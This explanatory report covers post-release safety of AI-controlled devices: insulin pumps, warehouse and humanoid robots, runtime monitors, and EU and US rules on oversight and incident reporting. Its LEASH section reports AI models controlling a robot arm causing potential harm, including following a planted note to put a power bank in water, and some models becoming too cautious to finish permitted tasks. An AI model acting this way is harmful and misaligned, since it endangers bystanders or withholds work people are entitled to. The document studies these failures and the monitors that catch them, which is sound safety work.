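The reports can reveal how devices fail, but not how often. A failure may go unreported because an emergency doctor treating ketoacidosis assumes that the patient missed some insulin, and the sensor has already been thrown away. *Themes, Rates, and Risk of Adverse Events of the Artificial Pancreas* searched MAUDE for four automated systems between 2016 and September 2023, and estimated rates by assuming that only one event in 100 is reported. If the true share were one in ten, the estimates would be ten times too high. Exact numbers of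 devices in use were also unavailable, because manufacturers keep their sales data confidential.

Publicity also changes the number of reports. Reports of serious injuries from Abbott's sensors rose from 736 to 860 in the six weeks after the US announcement. Some of the added reports may describe new injuries, and others may come from people who had only just learned why they had become ill. The US share of the original reports, about 8%, doesn't show that American users were safer, because they may have received fewer of the bad sensors, used them differently or reported fewer of their injuries.

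When a manufacturer finds a software fault, it needs to correct it quickly without introducing another. The FDA can approve specified changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan", in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can release those changes without a new application as long as it follows the plan.

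For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain its failed-tube detector every year. The plan could require each new version to catch at least 72% of failures in patients whose data was not used in training, with no more than 0.28 false alarms a day. A version that caught 80% but gave two false alarms a day would fail. The manufacturer could not use the same plan to let the detector start changing insulin doses.

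Such a plan covers only the tests that somebody thought to include, and some faults appear only under specific conditions. The FDA recorded one in version 7.9 of Tandem's pump software. When the pump lost contact with the sensor and glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap, Control-IQ+ could misjudge the trend and deliver too much or too little insulin. Tests with a continuous signal would miss this defect, and so would tests of lost signals at normal glucose levels.

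Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues note in *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) that the FDA's guidance on change plans for AI-enabled devices is final, while its guidance on managing such devices throughout their lives is still a draft. European law already requires monitoring of medical devices after release. Neither a change plan nor a software update could have repaired the Abbott sensors. Users had to throw them away, and until replacements arrived, those without another working sensor had to go back to pricking their fingers.

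## Warehouse and factory robots: automatic monitors where people are too slow

A worker who steps into the path of a warehouse robot may have half a second to react, while people who use insulin pumps usually have hours to notice a wrong dose. If the robot is travelling at 2 metres a second and the worker is walking towards it at 1.6, a two-metre gap closes in 0.56 seconds. Robot makers therefore leave the fastest decisions to automatic protection, including runtime monitors.

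### How much room a moving robot needs

Safety engineers calculate how far a robot must stay from a person to be able to stop before they touch. In simplified form, the standard calculation is:

distance = human speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot speed × reaction time + braking distance + margin

The first term covers both the system's reaction time and the robot's braking time, because the person keeps walking throughout. The robot travels at full speed until the system reacts, then covers its braking distance. The margin allows for sensor errors and outstretched arms.

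Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s, the speed engineers usually assume, towards a robot moving at 1.0 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the robot then needs 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop, and the margin is 0.1 metres:

1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.2 metres

If a human supervisor has to notice the danger and press a stop button, one second is a good reaction time:

1.6 × (1 + 0.4) + 1.0 × 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 3.54 metres

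The same robot, braking equally hard from other speeds, would need these distances:

| Robot speed | Automatic stop (0.1 s) | Person with a stop button (1 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.68 m | 2.57 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.20 m | 3.54 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 2.54 m | 5.78 m |

At 2 m/s, each robot would need about 105 square metres of clear space around it if a supervisor relied on the button, compared with 20 square metres for the automatic stop. With the button, the supervisor would also have to watch every robot in the area continuously.

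### Amazon's hazard analysis

Amazon's proposed answer comes from its head of robot safety, Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, presented at an MIT workshop in March. The presentation covers a robot that carries goods between storage and picking stations, day and night, among people, at up to 2 m/s. Learned software combines data from the robot's all-round laser scanner and forward-facing depth camera.

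Negri used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. The analyst first identifies the losses to prevent, such as an injured worker, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a robot moving fast near a person. The analyst then asks how each command in the system could cause a hazard. For example, a stop command could come late or not at all, or a resume command could come while somebody is still 0.8 metres away. Finally, the analyst works out what could make each of these happen.

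Most of the causes Negri describes involve no broken hardware. In one of these, the software was never trained on staff in yellow vests, so it confidently misclassifies them. In another, 50 robots share an area designed for 20, and the system's delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. According to the separation calculation, a robot moving at 1.0 m/s then needs about 41 centimetres more room. Engineers who tested one robot in an empty hall would find neither problem.

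The analysis leads to speed limits of 1.0 m/s within two metres of a person and 0.5 m/s within one metre. These limits are about right for the braking figures used above. A robot at 1.0 m/s needs 1.2 metres of clearance, slightly more than the one metre at which it must slow again, and a robot at full speed has to start braking well before the two-metre line. Negri also requires the robot to stay further from people than its braking distance, but this rule is much too weak alone. In the example, braking distance at 1.0 m/s is only 0.2 metres, because it leaves out the reaction time and the person's own movement.

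### A supervisor made of software

Negri starts from a design in which the robot can only drive normally or make an emergency stop, and its human operator receives only periodic logs. He proposes adding a software supervisor between the operator and the robot's navigation system. One part of the supervisor monitors the robot for failing sensors, delays, gradual loss of accuracy and data unlike anything in its training. A second part runs a virtual model of the robot to estimate upcoming risks. A third can change the robot's operating mode, lower its speed or order an emergency stop.

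If a sensor deteriorates, the supervisor must slow the robot to 0.5 m/s or less within two seconds. The robot has to acknowledge each safety command within 10 milliseconds, or the supervisor sends it again, up to three times. In the original design, radio interference could block an emergency stop undetected.

Two seconds is too long when somebody steps out from behind a shelf, so the robot's own controller handles that case. It must order a stop within 100 milliseconds of detecting the person in 95% of cases, and within 150 milliseconds in all cases. The supervisor mainly helps by slowing the robot beforehand in conditions where a quick stop might fail. This division of work is sensible, but both time limits are measured from when the software detects the person, so a robot could meet them and still hit somebody it detected late.

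The supervisor is a framework in development, and Negri reports no results from working warehouses. He states in his slides that the design satisfies all eight of its safety requirements, but this can only mean that it has a feature meant to meet each one. In March, the analysis, design and simulation were still under way, and Amazon had not yet scheduled the pilot.

The planned trials are also small for a company with so many robots. Ten robots would run for 30 days, then 120 for six months, for totals of 7,200 and about 525,000 robot-hours if they worked around the clock. If the system failed dangerously once every million robot-hours on average, there would be a 59% chance of no such failure in the longer trial. At the same rate, a million robots, the scale Negri has in mind, would average one every hour.

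### How a monitor checks a rule on a running robot

In *ROSMonitoring in Action*, Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026) tested a simpler kind of monitor, though only in simulation. They built it for ROS 2, a software platform that many research and industrial robots use. One ROS 2 program can send another a goal, such as driving to a certain spot. The second program accepts or rejects the goal, reports progress and returns a result. The monitor intercepts these messages and sends each one to a checker, which compares it with a set of rules and with what the robot is doing. The monitor then forwards or blocks the message.

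Their simulated robot was an arm on a wheeled base. The driving software did not know whether the arm was in a safe position, and the arm software did not know whether the base was moving. The researchers wrote three rules to connect the two:

- The robot may start driving only if its arm is folded or in a compact carrying position.
- It may not start a new arm movement while driving.
- It may not open its gripper while driving.

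In one test, the robot set off on a five-metre trip with a box, and after two metres a program sent the gripper a command to open. The monitor rejected the command because it had recorded that the driving software had accepted a goal and not yet finished it. The robot kept hold of the box and drove on. When the test was run without the monitor, the robot dropped the box. In the other test, the monitor blocked an arm movement in the same way.

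The monitor can reject a new goal before the robot acts on it, but once the robot has accepted the goal, the monitor must send a cancellation to stop the movement. Blocking the progress reports would only hide the movement from the program that requested it.

The tests covered only one forbidden request for each of the last two rules. The researchers never asked the robot to drive with its arm extended, so they didn't test whether the first rule blocks anything. The rules as written also seem to let the robot drive while its arm is unfolding. If a driving request arrived just after the arm started to move, the arm might still be close enough to its folded position to pass the check.

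Checking takes time as well. Paltrinieri and Ferrando ran about 8.4 million short computing tasks, half of them with the monitor. It typically added about 5 milliseconds to the smallest tasks and 17 to the largest. That delay hardly matters for a five-metre drive, but a run of 400 large tasks took 8.8 seconds with the monitor instead of 0.9. The checker in these tests approved everything without evaluating any rule, and the tasks ran one at a time, so a busy robot with complicated rules could wait longer.

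### What monitors miss

A monitor can enforce only the rules that somebody has written. The rule against opening the gripper would not stop a box from slipping out of it. Amazon's supervisor is meant to cover some unlisted hazards by reacting to unfamiliar data, whatever the cause. But it may miss errors that software makes on familiar images.

Wrong sensor data can make a robot and its monitor fail together, just as a faulty glucose sensor misleads both an insulin pump and its user. In one of Negri's scenarios, a passing robot blocks another robot's laser scanner for 67 milliseconds, about two scans, just as a person enters the blind spot. The monitor relies on the blocked robot's sensors, so it can't detect the person either. Amazon wants the robot to keep detecting people in at least 99% of cases when one type of sensor fails. That will be hard if the scanner fails, because the remaining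 camera covers only the area in front of the robot. A fixed camera above the aisle would protect people better, since a passing robot would be unlikely to block both it and the scanner at once.

Slow changes can also go undetected for too long. In Negri's example, a change in a warehouse's lighting lowers the software's accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months. His proposal requires an investigation within 24 hours once a safety measure worsens by more than 5%. If accuracy fell steadily, it would take more than two months to pass that threshold, and by then the software would be making nearly four times as many errors as at the start.

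Even a timely stop can be dangerous. A wheeled robot stays where its brakes leave it, but a walking robot needs power to balance and may fall if an emergency stop cuts that power. If a 1.7-metre humanoid toppled like a rigid rod, its head would hit the floor at

√(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7.1 metres a second

or about 25 kilometres an hour. It could also strike someone standing 1.2 metres away, the distance that was enough in the first example. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists safer responses for such machines, including moving into a stable stance, retreating under control and putting down the load. But these take longer than cutting the power, and they need working motors and software, which may be what has failed. Until a humanoid can reliably lower itself to the ground, people need to stay beyond the distance at which it could fall on them.

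### What a 96% success rate leaves out

Factories are already trying out humanoid robots. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a new model for controlling robots (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). According to *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (Gasgoo, 2026), Apollo 2 humanoids from the American company Apptronik used the model in a proof-of-concept project on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. They picked up loose metal brackets and put them in the right containers, with a 96% success rate.

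DeepMind did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line ran, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%, whereas 960 successes in 1,000 attempts would put it between about 95% and 97%.

A success rate also leaves out harm. A robot might swing a bracket past a worker's face and still put it in the right container. Another might drop nothing and touch nobody, but stop and ask for help. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends counting safe and unsafe outcomes separately, for successes as well as failures. In this invented example, two robots each complete 96 of 100 attempts:

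| Outcome | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 96 | 88 |
| Completed unsafely | 0 | 8 |
| Failed safely | 4 | 1 |
| Failed unsafely | 0 | 3 |

Robot B is much more dangerous, but both robots would have a reported success rate of 96%. DeepMind's figure doesn't show which one Apollo 2 resembles. Even 1,000 attempts without an injury would show, with 95% confidence, only that the injury rate was below about three per 1,000 attempts. At that upper limit, a robot that picked 1,000 brackets a shift would injure about three people per shift on average.

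The announcement did include a safety result. DeepMind released a test of hundreds of harmful instructions disguised as normal requests, and its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of them. But as 凤凰网 points out, Argon is not the model that moved the robots' arms, and a model that refuses harmful instructions can still carry out a harmless one dangerously. The trial result is also little evidence about falls, because it measured sorting with the arms and hands. DeepMind's robot models have been able to control a humanoid's whole body since the version that *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced in July.

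### When general-purpose AI models control robots

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured harm directly by having six general-purpose AI models control a robot arm in 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones, each with a hazard. In one task, a cat jumps into a laundry basket just as the robot is about to put a dumbbell in it. In another, a written note tells the robot to put a power bank in water.

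Harm rates ranged from 9% to 77%. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. Rates in ordinary work would probably be much lower, because every task was designed to invite a harmful mistake and the researchers counted potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. But a conventional safety system would have prevented few of these errors. For example, the path to the bowl of water was clear, so a collision check would have found nothing wrong.

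The researchers then added a monitor that assesses what an action would lead to. It checks the instruction, each proposed movement and each step that is hard to undo, such as opening the gripper or pouring, against the current camera images. Speed was again a problem. A general-purpose model took about 20 seconds per check, and a task needed ten or more checks, so the team switched to a faster kind of model that only returns a safety score.

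The monitor reduced harm for all six models, and four of them did no harm in the physical tasks. Thirteen tasks are too few to show that these four are safe. But some models were so cautious on the physical robot when people were nearby that they struggled to do the task, though they had managed similar scenes in simulation.

### Checking an update and taking it back

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, designed a series of checks for new versions of a robot's skills. The first checks test whether the robot's other programs can still use the skill, whether existing safety rules still constrain it, whether it behaves acceptably and whether the robot can still recover if it fails. The new version then runs in an isolated test and alongside the old version without controlling the robot. It takes over only after these steps, and it is then monitored so that the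 old version can be restored if needed.

The team compared this process with installing each update directly, using a simulated robot arm over six rounds of updates. Direct installation gave a task success rate of 72.9%, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. The staged process had no unsafe activations and a success rate of 67.4%. Running the new version alongside the old one also exposed regressions that the isolated test had missed. A drop of 5.5 percentage points in task success is a reasonable tradeoff for eliminating unsafe activations, if the result holds on real robots.

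When a new software version began to misbehave after activation, going back to the old one worked in only 79.8% of cases, so a company cannot count on it. The old version has to take over from wherever the new one left the robot, for example with its arm holding a heavy part over a conveyor, and it may never have been tested from that position. The robot should therefore put down its load and reach a stable position before it switches, if there is time.

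### What people still decide

Amazon's proposal gives people tasks that don't require them to react within a second. The human operator sets the robot's task and operating limits, can override it, and sees live measures of how well the safeguards are working. People also investigate when those measures worsen.

People also have to decide how many errors are acceptable. Amazon's target is to detect at least 98% of hazards across 50,000 test scenarios, which would allow 1,000 misses. Those misses might be spread over harmless situations, or many might involve workers crouching beside a shelf. The percentage would be the same either way, so somebody has to examine the misses before deciding whether the robot is ready.

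*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that a stopped robot resume only after the problem is resolved and its authority to act has been renewed, and that designers limit how often it may try to recover by itself. A person who takes over needs to know what the robot was doing, what hazard it detected, which actions are possible and how much time is left. Without that information, an operator facing a stopped line may simply press "resume".

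### Standards for industrial and humanoid robots

Negri argues that established machine-safety standards assume engineers can specify a machine's behaviour in advance, list its possible faults and validate it once. He is right that these assumptions don't fit learned software. But the older methods still work for simpler protections, such as a scanner that stops the robot for any nearby object. The scanner does not have to recognise a yellow vest, though it will also stop for a stray box.

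The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots, in 2025 and added its earlier guidance on robots that work beside people, including the separation calculation. Driverless industrial trucks have their own standard, ISO 3691-4. A technical report, TR 5469, covers AI in safety functions, and in March Negri expected a fuller specification, TS 22440, to appear during 2026. Standards are voluntary, but laws such as the EU's Machinery Regulation can give companies strong reasons to follow them.

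Humanoids fit these standards less well, because conventional machine safety relies heavily on cutting the power, and a robot that must actively keep its balance can fall when that happens. In 2025, ISO was still drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots of this kind. Meanwhile, a factory can put a humanoid behind a fence, as it would a conventional robot arm. The fence protects workers whatever the software does, but it loses much of the benefit of a robot that can work where people do.

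## What European and American rules require after release

European Union law will require the makers of many AI-controlled machines to make human oversight effective and to keep monitoring the machines after sale, but most of these duties don't apply until 2027 or 2028. US federal law does not require anyone to oversee a driverless car, but since 2021 the regulator has ordered companies to report crashes.

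### Which machines count as high-risk

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. AI in a physical product is high-risk if it is either a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the law also requires an outside body to assess that product before sale. The Act also lists high-risk uses, such as hiring staff or managing road traffic.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Software that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people. The maker of a delivery robot therefore could not avoid the rules by describing kerb detection as a way to deliver parcels faster.

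The Act treats the machines in the earlier cases very differently.

| Machine | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Automated insulin pump | High-risk if its software counts as AI, with most duties applying directly |
| Warehouse or delivery robot | May be high-risk, but the duties will come through the Machinery Regulation |
| Driverless car | Vehicle law applies instead, and future vehicle rules must take the Act's requirements into account |
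| Missile battery | Outside the Act, which excludes military use |

The high-risk rules were due to apply to listed uses from August 2026 and to products from August 2027. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the EU postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. It did not postpone the articles on monitoring and incident reporting by makers, but these cover only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems do not apply yet.

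Older designs have more time to comply. For example, if a company sells one unit of an insulin pump model before August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This spares companies from redesigning products already in use, but it could discourage safety improvements large enough to bring the pump under the rules.

### What makers and users must do

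Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
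- interrupt the system, for example with a stop button, so that it halts in a safe state.

The article requires human oversight to suit the risk, the setting and how independently the machine acts, but does not specify whether that means human approval or human supervision.

It is unusual for a law to name automation bias, but Skitka's flight experiment and the Swedish test-track study suggest that awareness alone does little to prevent it.

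Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the "deployer". The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system according to the maker's instructions. If it has reason to believe the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the maker and the authorities without undue delay.

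Article 72 requires the maker to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. The EU had intended to impose a standard template for these plans, but under the amendments the European Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. This lets makers fit the plan to their product, but authorities will find it harder to compare monitoring across makers.

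Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the maker to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to someone's health and serious damage to property or the environment. The maker must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably contributed, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer learns of the incident. For a death, the limit is 10 days. The first report may be incomplete. Makers of medical devices report most injuries under medical-device law instead.

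A near miss is not a serious incident, because the definition requires actual harm. But if it reveals a risk, the maker may still have to investigate and correct the fault.

### Why robots follow a different route

The amendments moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's articles do not apply directly. According to EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, the Machinery Regulation is now the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine (*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026).

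That regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an autonomous mobile machine, where relevant, to let a supervisor stop it remotely or move it to a safe position. The machine must give the supervisor an accurate view of its movement and surroundings and warn of danger, and it must not run while this supervisory function is off. It must also keep a record of safety software versions for five years after each upload, which would help investigators trace a regression.

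By 2 August 2028, the Commission must add requirements that reflect the AI Act's rules on design, human oversight, monitoring by makers and incident reports. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online guide to the changes, concludes that "the protection is not dropped, it is relocated". This is true of the makers' duties, but the Commission does not have to carry over Article 26 of the AI Act. Employers still have duties under workplace safety law, but those mainly protect their workers, not people on the pavement.

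Some robots may also fall outside the high-risk category. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment for safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour. This requirement clearly covers a robot that keeps learning in use, but it may not cover software whose training ended before release.

### A delivery robot that misjudges kerbs

Suppose a courier company runs 200 delivery robots on a city's pavements. On 1 March, the maker installs an update that sometimes places the edge of a kerb 20 centimetres too far away. By 4 March, several robots have stopped with a wheel hanging over the road. On 10 March, one falls off a kerb and breaks a pedestrian's hip. (All of this is invented.)

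If the AI Act applied in full, the maker would have to find the fault in the data it collects, and the courier company would have to monitor the robots according to the maker's instructions. But if those instructions told staff only to respond to alarms, and an overhanging wheel set off no alarm, the courier company could follow them and still miss the fault.

The overhanging wheels would probably have given the courier company reason to stop the robots on 4 March, six days before the injury. Once it told the maker, the maker would have to investigate and correct the fault, for example by restoring the old software.

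After the injury, the courier company would have to inform the maker immediately, and then the authorities. If the maker learned of the injury the same day, it would have to report it by 25 March, or by 20 March if the pedestrian had died. The maker would have to tell the authorities before starting any investigation that altered the robots in a way that might obscure the cause.

The position changes if the robot counts as machinery, as a slow pavement robot probably would.

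| Duty | AI Act in full | Robot that counts as machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | Maker and courier company | Maker, under monitoring rules due by August 2028 |
| Stop the robots | Courier company must suspend use, and maker must correct the fault | Maker must correct the fault and provide a remote stop from January 2027 |
| Report the injury | Courier company tells maker, and maker reports within 15 days | Maker must report a dangerous product from January 2027, with incident-reporting rules due by August 2028 |

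In March 2027, the maker would have to act once it had reason to believe its robots were dangerous, but the AI Act's 15-day limit would not apply. Even if the same events happened after August 2028, the amendments would not oblige the courier company to suspend the robots on 4 March. This is a serious gap, because the company's staff would probably be the first to see the wheels over the kerb.

### How the US regulates vehicles after sale

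In the EU, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it. American makers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA relies on investigations and recalls to deal with later faults. Those standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes and lights, not how software drives. A company whose vehicle does not meet them can apply for an exemption. Techdirt reports that Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox received one in the summer of 2026.

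The US government may eventually set standards for how autonomous vehicles drive. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing such requirements. OMB, the White House budget office, lists a planned rule that would begin with a request for public input on how to assess automated driving. NHTSA wants tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable" and metrics that track safety outcomes. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the agency has meanwhile withdrawn AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for overseeing driverless fleets.

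Self-certification lets companies put new technology on the road without waiting for a regulator to devise a test. But it also means NHTSA often learns about a fault only after it has caused driving errors on public roads, and the agency may then need months to establish whether a remedy worked, as in its open query into Waymo's school bus recall.

### The Standing General Order

NHTSA's main source of crash reports is its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies to named companies and covers crashes on public roads in which the automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact.

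| What happened | Driverless system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Report within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, over $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the vehicle hit something or crashed alone | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
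| A near miss or traffic violation | No report | No report |

The order's definition of a crash includes collisions that the automated vehicle allegedly contributed to without touching anything, so it can cover crashes that Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out. A company must also report allegations it has not verified, including those it learns about from the news. If it fails to report, it can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

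The American rule is stricter than the AI Act on injuries to pedestrians. If the delivery robot were a driverless vehicle on an American road, its maker would have five days to report that it had hit a pedestrian, even if the person was only bruised. The AI Act allows 15 days and requires a report only for serious harm.

The 2025 amendments removed most reports of minor damage, routine updates when nothing had changed, and the one-day deadline for reporting the worst crashes. Most of this looks sensible. Regulators learn little about a car's software when another driver bumps it at a red light, and even less from a monthly report that nothing happened. In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA estimated that companies would spend about 19,200 hours a year on reports, down from about 31,300.

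In the same notice, NHTSA asked for a three-year renewal of its permission to collect the reports and kept the order unchanged. Consumer Reports (2026) supported the renewal, as did most other commenters. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

### What the crash reports leave out

The order does not cover dangerous driving unless it causes a crash. Waymo's cars could pass stopped school buses and enter closed freeway lanes without triggering a report under it. NHTSA opened its school bus investigation after a media report. It declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work, and it can still learn about them from complaints and the press. But those sources depend on someone seeing the event, whereas the company has the car's records.

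The order also does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drove, so crash reports alone cannot show which company is safer. Suppose one company reports 40 crashes in 20 million miles and another reports 10 in 2 million. The first company has more crashes but a lower rate, at two per million miles compared with five. Crash counts can also mislead about a single company's trend. If its crashes rise by half while its mileage doubles, its crash rate has fallen by a quarter.

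NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports a year on driverless systems and 3,700 on driver assistance. The order requires driverless companies to report many minor crashes that carmakers can leave out for driver assistance, and the mileage is unknown, so these numbers do not show that driverless cars are more dangerous. NHTSA also acknowledges that companies sometimes classified driver assistance as a driverless system, or the reverse, in older reports.

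The agency argues that the order is an early-warning system, not a way to compare companies, and says it can request mileage during an investigation. That is a good reason not to rank companies by their reports, but a weaker one for not collecting mileage, because even an early warning is easier to interpret when the regulator knows whether a fleet has doubled in size. One figure a month from each of about 110 companies would add about 1,320 figures a year to more than 9,500 reports and updates. Carmakers might struggle to count miles in older cars that don't send data, but companies with driverless fleets already know how far their vehicles drive.

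Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the automated system, whether it was within its operating limits, and the written account of the crash. Without the version, nobody outside the company and NHTSA can see whether crashes rose after a particular update.

### Can a named supervisor make an unsafe machine look acceptable?

The American order gives lighter reporting duties to a system that has a human supervisor. The operator of a driverless car must report a crash if the car needs towing, but the maker of a car with driver assistance need not report the same crash if nobody goes to hospital and no airbag deploys. NHTSA explains the difference by saying that a driverless system does all the driving. This makes sense if the driver is an effective safeguard, but many of the Autopilot crashes that the agency reviewed happened because the driver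 was not an effective safeguard.

Ben Green of the University of Michigan made a broader form of this criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight these policies assign them. In his view, the policies can legitimise flawed systems by giving everyone a false sense of security. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, he would require the agency to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

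The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reached a similar view in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It warns that adding a person does not in itself improve decisions, and that companies should not use that person "to deflect accountability". It also rejects the assumption that a machine will hand over control in unusual situations, since the machine may not recognise them, a problem Waymo's cars had in closed lanes.

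The paper's clearest physical example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had software that could push the plane's nose down. Boeing expected pilots to handle unusual situations, and they had the authority to intervene. But they had too little information and training to understand what the plane was doing and override the software reliably, and two planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that effective oversight requires a person to know what the system can do, observe what it is doing, control it and intervene in time. They based these conditions on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests software agents that carry out tasks such as analysing data.

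The four conditions also apply well to robots. A supervisor who divides her attention equally among 30 of the courier company's robots sees each one for two seconds a minute. If a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second fails to recognise a kerb one metre ahead, it reaches the edge in 0.67 seconds. Even if she knows about the update and has a clear video picture and a working stop button, she can't intervene in time.

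Other parts of the laboratory research apply less well to robots. Scientists can examine an agent's records and rerun the analysis, but a courier company can't undo the injury if its robot breaks someone's hip. Robots are easier to oversee in one respect, because a person can see that a wheel has gone over a kerb without reading a log.

### What would prove that oversight is effective

A defender of the AI Act can argue that it requires more than naming a supervisor. Article 14 requires effective oversight, and Article 26 requires the supervisor to have training and authority. The Act also has separate requirements for accuracy and risk management, under which the maker must first reduce risks through design as far as it can. The maker therefore cannot use a supervisor to justify selling a robot that cannot recognise kerbs.

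This is a good answer to the claim that the law accepts oversight in name only, but it does not address Green's claim that people often cannot do the job. A company could provide a stop button, a training course and a written procedure without measuring whether its supervisors catch errors. The European Union's amended Act will not solve this problem through its general rule on staff knowledge, because the rule now requires companies to support their staff's understanding of AI but not to guarantee any particular level of it.

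The best evidence would come from testing supervisors at their usual workload with faults they do not expect. The courier company could feed simulated kerb failures into the supervisor's ordinary screen and record how many she stops in time. If she stopped all of 29 failures, the company could be 95% confident that she stops more than 90% of them in general. To show with the same confidence that she stops more than 99%, she would need to stop 299 in a row.

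These results would apply only to that workload and that kind of fault, so the company would need to repeat the test after giving her more robots or changing the screen. If she failed because she had too little time, more training would not help, and the maker would have to slow the robot near kerbs or add a separate sensor that stops it at an edge. The Commission could ask for such tests in its 2027 guidance on monitoring plans, so that authorities could check a measured result as well as a supervisor's name.
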